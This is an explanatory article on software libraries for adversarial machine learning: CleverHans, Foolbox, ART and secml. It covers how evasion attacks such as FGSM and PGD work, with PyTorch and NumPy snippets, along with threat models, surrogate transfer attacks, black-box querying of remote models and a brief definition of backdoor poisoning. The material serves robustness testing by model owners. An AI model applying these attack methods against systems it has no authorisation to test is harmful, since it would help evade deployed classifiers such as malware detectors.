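# Software libraries for attacking and defending machine-learning models: designs and their trade-offs

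## What an attack library has to do

An attack library is software that implements attacks on machine-learning models, often along with defences and measurements. Researchers and engineers run these attacks on their own models to see how those models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. The field, called adversarial machine learning, has early roots in spam filtering and malware detection. It spread to image and speech recognition during the 2010s and now also covers language models.

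When a model keeps its accuracy under attack, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the test result alone can't show which. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues used this problem to argue for shared software in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which describes CleverHans, one of the first attack libraries. They argued that nobody can compare benchmarks if every team writes its own version of an attack. They also wrote that a high score against the library's attacks assures researchers that a model is robust. That claim is too strong, because a shared attack can still be too weak for the model being tested. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge warned in *Foolbox* (2017), their report on a competing library, that practical attacks are heuristics, and that when they fail they can make a model look robust when it isn't. They advised running as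 many attacks as possible and keeping the best result.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look the same to people. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered pictures until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

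Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted again in 2017). They worked on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker changes the file the model will examine without altering the trained model, and security researchers still use the paper's term, "evasion", for this kind of attack.

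Poisoning happens earlier, during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as inserting or modifying training examples, or tampering with the model's parameters, at that stage. In a backdoor attack, which is one kind of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger an error.

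Any test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker's knowledge makes the largest practical difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals. Few real attackers have this much access, but Vassilev and colleagues justify assuming it because it shows how the system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include the model's confidence in each class, the attacker can use many queries to estimate which changes help. If they include only the final label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between two labels. Recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

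An attacker without access to the target model's internals can also collect data similar to its training data, label it by querying the target, train a surrogate classifier on it and attack the surrogate, as Biggio and colleagues described. This works because inputs that fool one model can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

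### Arrays, derivatives and the input gradient

NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, does arithmetic on whole arrays of numbers at a time. It can add, clip, take signs and multiply matrices, which is enough to run a trained network from an input to a prediction. It cannot differentiate what it computes, and it runs on the CPU.

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are learning libraries, general software for building and training models. They offer much the same array operations and can run them on GPUs, chips that apply one operation to thousands of numbers at once. They also provide automatic differentiation. As the program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, the library records the operations. It then works backward through the record from the loss, using the chain rule to combine the known derivative of each operation. One backward pass gives the derivative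 of the loss with respect to every number the programmer has chosen, and usually takes about as much computation as a few forward passes.

Two sets of numbers go into the loss L: the model's weights θ and the input x. Training holds the examples fixed and uses the gradient for the weights, ∇θL, to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put the two together in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

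min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change δ to an input x with correct label y. The outer minimum is training the model on the inputs the attack produces. Many attack libraries include this defence, which is called adversarial training.

Machine-learning libraries are built mainly for training, so by default they compute gradients for the weights and not for the input. A programmer can get the input's gradient by adding one line, which marks the input as needing a gradient in PyTorch or tells the recorder to watch it in TensorFlow. Without automatic differentiation, the work is much greater because each type of model needs its own derivation. Biggio and colleagues derived their gradients by hand. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights.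 For a support vector machine, which compares an input with stored training examples, it depends on the derivative of the comparison function. For a neural network with one hidden layer, it takes a chain of four partial derivatives.

The other fallback is to change each input number slightly, one at a time, and measure how the loss changes. A small colour image from CIFAR-10, a common test set, holds 3,072 numbers, so one gradient takes 3,073 runs of the model. Rauber and colleagues included one attack that computes gradients this way and noted that it suits only small inputs. Neither fallback works for some models, such as decision trees. A decision tree's output jumps between constant values, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker must search without one.

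### The parts of an attack

Every attack needs a model, a success criterion, a distance measure and a search procedure. Rauber and colleagues organized Foolbox's code around these components.

The success criterion defines what counts as an error. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve. Another criterion might require the correct label to drop out of the model's top five.

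The distance measures how far the altered input has moved from the original. Most attacks use one of four:

- L∞, the largest change to any single number in the input
- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes
- L0, the count of numbers changed at all

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the tester allows. For images, a common choice is 8/255 under L∞, which lets every pixel change by up to eight brightness levels out of 255.

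The search procedure is the part that gives an attack its name. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a very simple one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, +1 or −1. A small change η raises the loss by roughly η·∇ₓL, the sum of each component's change times its derivative. If no component may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every component moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. The clip then moves any value outside the valid range, such as a pixel brighter than white, back into it.

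In PyTorch the whole attack takes four lines:

```python
x = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
x_adv = (x + eps * grad.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
```

The rough estimate η·∇ₓL holds only near x. On a curved loss surface the gradient at the starting point may point the wrong way a short distance later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

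xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Under L∞ this means limiting each component to within ε of its original value, and under L2 it means shrinking the whole change to length ε. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters. For each of five examples from CIFAR-10 and the MNIST set of handwritten digits, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The evidence comes from two small image datasets and from networks whose gradients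 usefully guided the search.

### A model with two features

A model small enough to check by hand illustrates all of this. Its input has two features, a and b, and its score is 2a − b. A positive score means a correct answer. The input (0.5, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the model gets it right.

The loss is the negative of the score. Its gradient with respect to the input is (−2, 1), so lowering a or raising b increases the loss. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.5, −0.4), which a training program would use to increase both weights but which is of no use to an attacker. With ε = 0.3, the sign step lowers a by 0.3 and raises b by 0.3. The input becomes (0.2, 0.7) and the score falls to 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the attack succeeds.

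PGD with steps of 0.1 takes three steps to reach the same point, (0.2, 0.7). It passes through (0.4, 0.5), with a score of 0.3, and (0.3, 0.6), with a score of 0. A fourth step would lead to (0.1, 0.8), which is outside the budget, so the projection would bring it back to (0.2, 0.7). The extra steps gain nothing because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for such models the single sign step is the most damaging change that the L∞ budget allows. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

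The example also shows why images are easy to attack. Each unit of ε moves the score by the sum of the absolute weights, here 2 + 1 = 3, and that sum grows with the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel were a feature and the average absolute weight stayed the same, a budget of 0.001 would move the score by about 1.18, nearly twice the margin of 0.6.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

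Dividing the margin by the same sum gives the smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary, 0.6/3 = 0.2. This budget moves the input to (0.3, 0.6), where the score is zero, and any larger budget allows an error. The smallest change depends on how distance is measured. Under L2, it has length 0.6/√5, about 0.27, and moves a twice as far as b. Under L1, it lowers only a, by 0.3.

Attacks fall into two types, one for each of these questions. A fixed-budget attack searches for the worst error within a given ε. At ε = 0.3 it returns the input with score −0.3, but at ε = 0.1 it can lower the score only to 0.3, so it fails. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, which here is just over 0.2.

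Biggio and colleagues argued for using the whole budget, because a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the decision threshold by shifting the threshold slightly. If the two-feature model's threshold moved from zero to −0.1, an input pushed just past zero would no longer fool it, but the one at −0.3 still would. Rauber and colleagues held that the minimum change is the most comparable measure of robustness. It does spare the tester from choosing ε, and that choice can change which of two models ranks higher. But outside simple cases like the two-feature model, nobody can compute the true minimum. An attack finds some change that works, and a better attack might find a smaller one.

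Cinà, Rony and colleagues connect minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks in *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack implementations. They define the attack success rate at budget ε as the share of test inputs for which the attack found an error at distance ε or less. If a minimum-norm attack returns distances of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 for three inputs, its success rate is one third at ε = 0.1 and two thirds at ε = 0.3. The same run gives the success rate at every other budget. To get minimum distances from a fixed-budget attack, the tester has to do a line search, repeating the attack at different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeds.

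Libraries differ in how much of this they do for the user. CleverHans takes ε as a setting for FGSM, while the original Foolbox searched for the smallest ε. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), offers both. Its search raises ε in equal steps until the attack succeeds, so the step size limits its precision. With steps of 0.15 on the two-feature model, the attack would fail at 0.15 and succeed at 0.30, so the search would report 0.30 instead of the true minimum of 0.2.

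### Where the attack code should run

The main libraries appeared within about four years. The dates below are those of the first paper or report on each.

| Year | Library |
|---|---|
| 2016 | CleverHans (October), AdversariaLib (November) |
| 2017 | Foolbox |
| 2018 | ART |
| 2019 | advertorch, secml |
| 2020 | DeepRobust, EagerPy, Torchattacks |

Corona, Biggio and Maiorca called their package the first open-source library of its kind in *AdversariaLib* (2016), a month after the first CleverHans report.

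An attack library has to combine two kinds of computation, both shown in the four lines of PyTorch above. Computing the gradient requires the learning library that holds the model, while any array software can take signs, add and clip. Attack libraries handle this in three ways. The first is a wrapper, an object that holds the model and offers fixed methods for predictions and gradients, so that the attack itself can be ordinary NumPy code. ART and the original Foolbox work this way. The second is a numerical layer, which gives the attack a single set of array operations whatever learning library the model comes from. The attack library can supply its own array type, as secml does, or use a translation layer such as EagerPy, which passes each operation to the learning library that holds the data. The third is to write the attacks for one learning library, as advertorch did for PyTorch and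 CleverHans at first did for TensorFlow. This keeps the model, the gradient and the arithmetic in one place, but users of other learning libraries need a different attack library.

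## Wrapping every model behind one interface

Rauber and colleagues complained in 2017 that most published attacks had either no public code or code for only one learning library. Versions of the same attack also differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly. They responded by putting a wrapper between the attack and the model, so that nobody has to write the same attack more than once.

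This design reduces the number of attack implementations needed. Foolbox came with more than 15 attacks and wrappers for six learning libraries: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet. Writing each attack separately for each library would have taken at least 90 implementations. With a common interface, each attack is written once and each library needs one wrapper. Supporting a seventh library takes one more wrapper, which only has to supply predictions and gradients.

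A shared interface also makes comparisons between models more reliable. If the same attack code runs against a PyTorch model and a TensorFlow model, a difference in their scores can't come from two programmers interpreting the same paper differently. It could still come from the wrappers, since each has its own code, or from attack settings that happen to work better against one of the models.

ART extended the idea beyond neural networks. IBM Research's announcement of version 1.4, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, explains that business users often keep their data in tables and that ART should let them test conventional models with the same methods as neural networks. For example, a bank might be choosing between a PyTorch neural network and XGBoost decision trees to screen loan applications. A black-box attack that works through a wrapper can test both, whereas an attack library that accepts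 only PyTorch models can test only the neural network.

### The original Foolbox

Foolbox has a module for each of the four parts of an attack (models, criteria, distances and attacks) and a fifth for results. A model wrapper takes the learning library's own representation of a model, such as a network module in PyTorch or a pair of symbolic input and output tensors in TensorFlow. The criteria for a successful attack include wrong labels and confidence thresholds, such as the probability of the original class falling below a chosen value. The distances divide every change by the width of the valid range, so pixels running from 0 to 255 and pixels running from 0 to 1 give the same distance. The results module stores the smallest successful change found so far and the model, criterion and distance used to find it. A user can pass that record back to an attack to resume a long run.

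Rauber and colleagues defined a model's robustness R as the average size of the smallest change that fools it:

R = average over x of ρ(x), where ρ(x) = min over δ of d(x, x + δ), such that x + δ is adversarial

Here d is the distance measure. Under this definition, each attack has to search for the smallest change with which it succeeds. Foolbox's FGSM, for example, computes the gradient once and then looks for the smallest step along the gradient's sign that causes an error.

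The two-feature model from the previous section shows why the Foolbox paper advises running several attacks. Its score is 2a − b and its input is (0.5, 0.4). FGSM has to move both features equally, so it reaches the decision boundary when each has moved by 0.2. Foolbox's mean squared distance is then (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. Foolbox also has a plain gradient attack, which steps along the gradient itself and so moves feature a twice as far as feature b. It reaches the boundary with changes of 0.24 and 0.12, a distance of 0.036. The smaller distance is the better estimate of ρ(x), and for this model it is exact.

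Internal tuning only partly protects users from bad settings. To save computation, Foolbox tunes just some of the settings of its more complex attacks, and an untuned setting can still leave an attack too weak. Tuning also means that running the same code under a new release may not reproduce published results. Rauber and colleagues therefore gave a new minor version number to any release that could affect benchmark results. They told users to compare two models only under the same major and minor version, and to report that version along with the inputs, attacks, non-default settings, criterion and distance.

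The wrapper also made it possible to combine two models. Foolbox's `CompositeModel` takes its predictions from one model and its gradients from another. In outline:

```python
class CompositeModel:
    def predictions(self, x):
        return self.forward_model.predictions(x)

    def gradient(self, x, label):
        return self.backward_model.gradient(x, label)
```

Suppose the two-feature model rounded each feature to one decimal place before scoring it. The score would then be a step function with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so FGSM would not move the input. A composite can take its gradient from the same model without the rounding. With ε = 0.3, FGSM then moves the input to (0.2, 0.7) as before, and the rounding model misclassifies it too. The attack's code doesn't change. The same class handles transfer attacks, where the gradients come from a surrogate the attacker trained.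 In both cases, the attack's success is limited by how well the substitute gradient matches the real model.

Foolbox itself later dropped the NumPy wrapper design. Its 2020 rewrite, Foolbox Native, runs on a translation layer.

### How ART matches attacks to models

Foolbox sorted its attacks by what they need from a model: gradients, class scores or only the final label. ART builds a similar sorting into its wrapper classes. In the version that Nicolae and colleagues describe, every wrapper inherits from the base class `Classifier`. This class defines `predict` and `fit` (which trains the model) and stores the input's shape and valid range of values, which is enough for a black-box attack.

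Add-on classes called mixins supply the rest. One adds two gradient methods, `loss_gradient` and `class_gradient`. The first returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, an array of the same shape as the input. The second returns a separate gradient for each class's output. FGSM and PGD need only the loss gradient. DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to each class boundary and steps toward the nearest, needs the class gradients, which take more memory. For a CIFAR-10 image, the loss gradient has 3,072 numbers, and the gradients for all ten classes have 30,720.

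Another add-on, for neural networks, gives access to the outputs of inner layers. Decision trees have a separate class because their gradients are useless. That class's `get_trees` method returns the trees so that other code can read the thresholds at which the output jumps.

| Method | Models that can supply it | Examples of what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `predict` | Any model, including a plain Python function | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump |
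| `loss_gradient` | Neural networks and some conventional models, such as logistic regression | FGSM, PGD |
| `class_gradient` | Neural networks and some conventional models | DeepFool, Jacobian Saliency Map Attack |
| `get_activations` | Neural networks | Feature Adversaries |
| `get_trees` | Sets of decision trees | A method that verifies the robustness of trees |

ART checks whether an attack is compatible with a model when a user creates the attack. *Research Code Onboarding with IBM Bob*, a machine-generated guide to the code of version 1.20.1, describes how each attack lists its requirements and a function called `is_estimator_valid` checks the model's wrapper against them. A user who tries to run PGD on a random forest gets an error straight away instead of a misleadingly high robustness score.

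The check covers which methods a wrapper has, but it can't guarantee that they are useful. For a scikit-learn model, someone must derive the gradient by hand, as Biggio and colleagues did for their models. According to the same guide, ART lacks this derivation for support vector machines that use the sigmoid kernel, a type of comparison function, so the wrapper's gradient method raises an error for them. Similarly, a `predict` method that returns only labels is little use to ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from how the model's confidence changes when the input changes slightly. Such slight changes usually leave the label the same, so ZOO can't estimate a gradient from them.

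The most general wrapper is `BlackBoxClassifier`. It needs a function that takes a NumPy array of inputs and returns one row per input, with a 1 in the column of the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. The function could send each input to a model on someone else's server:

```python
def ask_service(x):
    labels = send_to_server(x)
    return np.eye(10)[labels]

target = BlackBoxClassifier(
    ask_service, input_shape=(28, 28, 1),
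    nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0, 1))
```

According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation, users can also give a black-box wrapper a table of recorded inputs and labels instead of a function. A table is of little use for an evasion attack, which keeps generating inputs that aren't in it. Calling `fit` on a black-box wrapper raises an error because ART can't train the model behind it.

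In 2020, version 1.3.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) replaced `Classifier` with a broader base class, `BaseEstimator`, so that ART could wrap object detectors and other models that do more than assign one label. ART's *art.estimators* page shows the same arrangement as before, with a base class for prediction and training and separate add-ons for loss gradients, neural networks and decision trees.

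### Wrappers around wrappers

A wrapper can hold another wrapper if both offer the same methods. The outer wrapper can then change what an attack receives without changing the attack or the model. Nicolae and colleagues describe one outer wrapper that averages predictions and gradients over random transformations of the input, and another that replaces the true gradient with an estimate from predictions alone.

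The estimate works by trial. The wrapper draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ from a Gaussian distribution, shifts the input a small distance σ along each, and computes the loss at every shifted point. It then averages the directions, giving more weight to those that raised the loss:

estimated gradient ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

For a linear model, this average approaches the true gradient as n grows, so on the two-feature model it would end up near (−2, 1). PGD still calls `loss_gradient` and receives an array of the usual shape, but each gradient now requires at least n predictions instead of one backward pass. ART's PGD takes 100 steps by default, so with n = 20 a single input would need at least 2,000 predictions.

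The ART wrapper lets a tester who owns a model simulate an attacker who has no access to its internals, then compare the result with a white-box attack on the same model. This explains why ART's documentation gives the inner model's type as a classifier that supplies gradients, even though the wrapper is meant to work without them.

Other projects have added their own layers. heart-library's *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch* extends ART's PyTorch wrapper so that it also fits the interface of another testing programme, JATIC. An attack on a PyTorch model wrapped this way passes through two interfaces.

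### One PGD step through a wrapper

ART's original attacks run in NumPy. A PyTorch model works on tensors, PyTorch's own arrays, which usually sit in the GPU's memory. The wrapper has to move the data in both directions every time the attack needs a gradient. mlcodepatterns, a collection of code changes from public projects, preserves one of ART's PyTorch gradient routines from February 2019. Condensed and with simpler names, it does this:

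```python
def loss_gradient(self, x, y):
    x_t = torch.from_numpy(self.prepare(x)).float().to(self.device)
    x_t.requires_grad = True
    y_t = torch.from_numpy(y.argmax(axis=1)).to(self.device)

    loss = self.loss_fn(self.model(x_t), y_t)
    self.model.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()

    grad = x_t.grad.cpu().numpy()
    return self.undo_prepare(grad)
```

The attack then takes its step in NumPy:

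```python
g = classifier.loss_gradient(x_adv, y)
x_adv = x_adv + eps_step * np.sign(g)
x_adv = np.clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
x_adv = np.clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
```

The two-feature model can follow this path if it stores its weights a little differently. Suppose it expects its first feature divided by 0.5 and then subtracts the second feature from it. The score is still 2a − b, but the wrapper now does the division. Many image models need the same kind of preparation because their builders trained them on pixels after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

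PGD has taken one step of 0.1 and stands at (0.4, 0.5). The next step goes as follows:

1. The attack passes the NumPy array (0.4, 0.5) to the wrapper.
2. The wrapper divides the first number by 0.5, which gives (0.8, 0.5).
3. It turns this array into a tensor, copies it to the GPU and marks it as needing a gradient.
4. The model computes the score, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The loss is −0.3.
5. The backward pass gives the gradient for the prepared input, (−1, 1).
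6. The wrapper copies the gradient to the CPU's memory as a NumPy array.
7. It divides the first component by 0.5, as the chain rule requires, and returns (−2, 1).
8. The attack takes the signs, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to its position, which gives (0.3, 0.6). Both changes are within the budget of 0.3, so the projection leaves the point alone.

The seventh action is easy to get wrong without anyone noticing. If the wrapper skipped it and returned (−1, 1), the L∞ attack would still work, because the signs are the same. An L2 attack follows the gradient's direction, so it would move both features equally instead of moving feature a twice as far as feature b, and would need a larger change to cause an error. With a shared wrapper, developers have to solve such problems only once, but a mistake in it affects every attack that uses it.

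PyTorch's backward pass also computes gradients for the model's weights and adds them to any already stored, so the wrapper clears the old ones with `zero_grad`. On Nvidia GPUs, the underlying software can't run a backward pass through recurrent networks, which process sequences, while the model is in evaluation mode. According to ART's documentation, the wrapper gets around this by switching the network to training mode and freezing the layers that would otherwise behave differently in that mode.

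With the default 100 steps, this path carries data to the GPU and back 100 times for each batch of inputs, which takes time.

### What the interface leaves out

PyTorch's automatic differentiation relies on a record of operations called the computation graph. The conversion to NumPy breaks that record, so the attack returns an array without the information about how its values depend on the original input, the step size or the model's weights. Code outside the attack therefore can't differentiate through the attack.

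Suppose a researcher wants to tune PGD's step size α by gradient ascent. On the two-feature model, each step raises the loss by 3α, so two steps take it from −0.6 to −0.6 + 6α, and the derivative with respect to α is 6. If the whole attack ran in PyTorch with its record intact, one backward pass would return this derivative. With a NumPy attack, the researcher has to run the attack at several step sizes and compare the results. The short FGSM program in the previous section also discards its record, by calling `detach`. Its user can keep the record by deleting that call, but a NumPy user has no way to keep one.

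Most users never need to differentiate through the attack itself. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues set it up treats the altered input as fixed data and differentiates only the training loss at that input, so an attack that returns NumPy arrays is good enough. Differentiating through the attack matters mainly to researchers who optimize something around it, such as its settings, its starting points or a transformation that comes before it.

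An attack can also use only what the wrapper has a method for. The user chooses a loss when creating ART's PyTorch wrapper, and `loss_gradient` returns the gradient of that loss only. Attacks that compare inner layers or rely on a specially designed loss need other methods, and ART has added some. Version 1.3.0 introduced gradients of custom losses at any layer for Keras models, according to release notes reproduced by PyUp, and the current PyTorch wrapper has a similar method. Each addition covers only some models, so attacks that depend on it don't work with every wrapper.

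Access to inner layers is unreliable. ART tries to infer the names and order of a network's layers from the model object, but according to its documentation, the result is not guaranteed to be correct.

Even with the wrapper, users have to handle some differences between learning libraries themselves. ART's example notebook for PyTorch, nbviewer's *attack feature adversaries pytorch.ipynb*, loads the MNIST digits and then moves the colour dimension from last to first, as PyTorch's image layers expect. Users must also know whether the model returns probabilities or raw scores (logits). The wrapper accepts either, but the documentation recommends raw scores. When a model is very confident, its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and barely change, so gradients that pass through them can almost vanish and weaken the attack.

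### ART's attacks for particular libraries

ART dropped its rule of one implementation per attack in 2020, when version 1.3.0 added separate versions of PGD for PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 alongside the NumPy one. A NumPy version, where one exists, works with every learning library, while a framework-specific version has to support only its own. According to the release notes, the change was meant to let framework-specific versions run "as fast and accurate as possible" and to let the inventors of an attack contribute their original code without translating it into NumPy.

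The *art.attacks.evasion* page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documents a PyTorch version of PGD that accepts only ART's PyTorch wrapper. That wrapper's `loss_gradient` now takes and returns either NumPy arrays or tensors, so the steps of the attack can stay in PyTorch without repeated conversions. This makes the loop faster, but the attack as a whole still takes and returns a NumPy array, so outer code can't differentiate through it.

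The release notes describe framework-specific attacks as "accurate" as well as "fast". The first is the bigger concession for a library built on a shared interface, as an attack called Adversarial Patch illustrates. The attack designs a patch that fools a model wherever it appears in an image. It rotates and scales the patch, pastes it into many images and improves it by gradient steps. In the NumPy version, the wrapper's gradient stops at the finished image, so the attack has to carry it back through the pasting, scaling and rotation with its own approximate code. The TensorFlow version can include these operations in the computation graph. The release notes state that its gradients are more accurate than the NumPy version's, but give no measurements.

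ART then extended the approach to other parts of the library. Version 1.4.0 added defences that prepare the input in PyTorch or TensorFlow code, according to the release notes on Safety CLI. A later release did the same for random image transformations, so that gradients could pass through them exactly. Version 1.17.0 added a composite attack and an adversarial training method for PyTorch alone, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases*. The front page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists eight evasion attacks with PyTorch in their names, four of which are available only for PyTorch. Six of the nine adversarial training methods listed there are for PyTorch.

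This weakens the argument from comparability. A tester who wants to run PGD on both a PyTorch network and a scikit-learn model can use the slower NumPy implementation for both, or use two implementations and assume they behave the same way. The implementations don't always offer the same options. According to the guide to version 1.20.1, ART has disabled momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, in the TensorFlow implementation of PGD. The implementations also have different bugs. In early 2025, version 1.19.1 fixed a missing transfer to the GPU or other device in the PyTorch implementation (NewReleases, *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.1*).

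NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* reports that ART 1.20.0, from mid-2025, removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, along with the attacks written only for them. The same release added support for recent YOLO models, a widely used family of object detectors. The documentation's front page still lists both removed libraries. Someone with an old MXNet model can keep an earlier release of ART, or wrap the model's prediction function as a black box and lose access to its gradients.

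According to AppSec Santa, ART still supports libraries including PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and the decision-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM. In June 2026, the newest release listed on releasealert.dev's page *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* was version 1.20.1.

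## Giving the library its own numerical layer

With a wrapper, the attack's arithmetic runs in NumPy and the model's runs in its own learning library. A numerical layer gives both the same kind of array. The secml library, from the University of Cagliari and the Italian company Pluribus One, has its own array type and implements its own gradients for many conventional models. EagerPy, written by the Foolbox developers, instead gives PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy arrays one set of methods and passes every call to the array's original library, which does the arithmetic.

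### Dense and sparse data in secml

The Cagliari group had already released AdversariaLib, which wrapped scikit-learn and FANN, a neural-network library written in C (Corona and colleagues). Melis, Demontis and colleagues had been working on the newer library, *secml*, for more than five years when they presented it in 2019.

The group's background in spam and malware detection explains the array type. Security data often comes as wide tables in which almost every entry is zero. Suppose a malware detector checks each phone app for 100,000 possible features and a typical app has 100 of them. A NumPy array stores every entry, including the zeros, which takes 800 kilobytes per app at eight bytes per entry. SciPy's sparse format stores only the non-zero values and their positions, which takes about 1.2 kilobytes. Data for 10,000 apps would take 8 gigabytes in the NumPy array and 12 megabytes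 in the sparse format.

secml's `CArray` can hold either kind:

```python
d = CArray([[0, 0, 3]])                 # dense, held as a NumPy array
s = CArray([[0, 0, 3]], tosparse=True)  # sparse, held as a SciPy matrix
s.get_data()                            # returns the SciPy matrix
```

According to SecML's documentation, every other class in the library takes and returns `CArray` objects. A developer can therefore write `x.dot(w)` once in an attack, and `CArray` calls the dense or sparse routine as needed.

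Dense and sparse arrays don't always behave alike, though. SecML's *CHANGELOG* (2021) records that the projection onto an L1 budget gave different results for dense and sparse copies of the same data because of a type conversion. The projection also crashed on some sparse data, and version 0.14.1 fixed both faults.

Some operations also destroy sparsity. If a scaler adds a constant to every feature, the zeros become non-zero and computations can no longer skip them. SecML's linear scaler converts its result to a dense array before adding the constant, so a malware detector that scales its inputs this way loses the benefit of sparsity at that step.

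`CArray` suits images less well because it keeps data in at most two dimensions. It flattens anything larger and stores the original shape separately. A batch of ten CIFAR-10 images becomes a table with ten rows and 3,072 columns, which has to be returned to its original shape before a convolutional network can process it.

### Gradients derived by hand

scikit-learn trains models but doesn't differentiate them. Melis and colleagues worked out the derivatives for its classifiers on paper and wrote them into secml as ordinary code. The source code for the support vector machine shows the division of labour: scikit-learn does the training, and SecML copies out the learned weights and adds a `_forward` method for the score and a `_backward` method for the gradient.

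A real system often has several parts in a row, such as a scaler followed by a classifier. secml treats each part as a module with its own backward method and combines them with the chain rule. Take the two-feature model with weights 2 and −1, and put a scaler in front of it that divides a by 0.5 and b by 2. (In the previous section the model's weights made up for the scaling. Here they stay as they are, so the score changes.) In outline, the two modules are:

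```python
class Scaler:                  # m = (2, 0.5)
    def forward(self, x):
        return x * self.m
    def backward(self, g):
        return g * self.m

class LinearClassifier:        # v = (2, -1)
    def forward(self, x):
        return x @ self.v
    def backward(self, g):
        return g * self.v
```

The input (0.5, 0.4) becomes (1.0, 0.2) after scaling, and the score is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. To get the gradient, secml goes through the modules in reverse. The classifier's backward method starts from 1, the derivative of the score with respect to itself, and returns (2, −1). The scaler multiplies this by (2, 0.5) and returns (4, −0.5), the gradient of the score with respect to the original input. Per unit of change, feature a affects the score eight times as much as b in the original input, compared with twice as much in the scaled input. An attack that ignored the scaler would still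 lower the score, but it would need an L2 change of 0.47 to reach the decision boundary instead of 0.45.

A developer can check such a derivation numerically. Raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the score from 1.80 to 1.84, and 0.04 divided by 0.01 is 4, which matches the derived value.

The same arrangement covers support vector machines with curved boundaries. With stored training examples sᵢ and the common Gaussian comparison function, the score and its gradient are:

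f(x) = Σ αᵢ·k(x, sᵢ) + b, where k(x, s) = exp(−γ‖x − s‖²)

∇f(x) = Σ αᵢ · 2γ(sᵢ − x) · k(x, sᵢ)

Each αᵢ is a learned coefficient, b is a constant and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the only stored example is at 0, and α and γ are both 1, an input at 1 has a similarity of 0.37 and the score has a gradient of −0.74, so moving the input further away lowers the score. secml implements the comparison function as a separate module. The classifier's backward method returns the coefficients αᵢ, and the comparison module turns them into a gradient for x.

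Hand-derived gradients can also save computation, because automatic differentiation always needs a forward pass first. A linear classifier's gradient is its weights for any input, so computing it requires no forward pass. Since version 0.12, SecML has not run the forward pass by default when computing a gradient, and a later release added a setting for modules that need one. The Gaussian function's derivative, however, contains the function's own value, so SecML stores that value from the forward pass to avoid computing it twice.

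A library with its own numerical layer needs a new gradient derivation for every type of model, and random forests have no useful gradient to derive. Melis and colleagues list random forests among the models secml can attack, but the attack has to search without a gradient or use one from a surrogate model.

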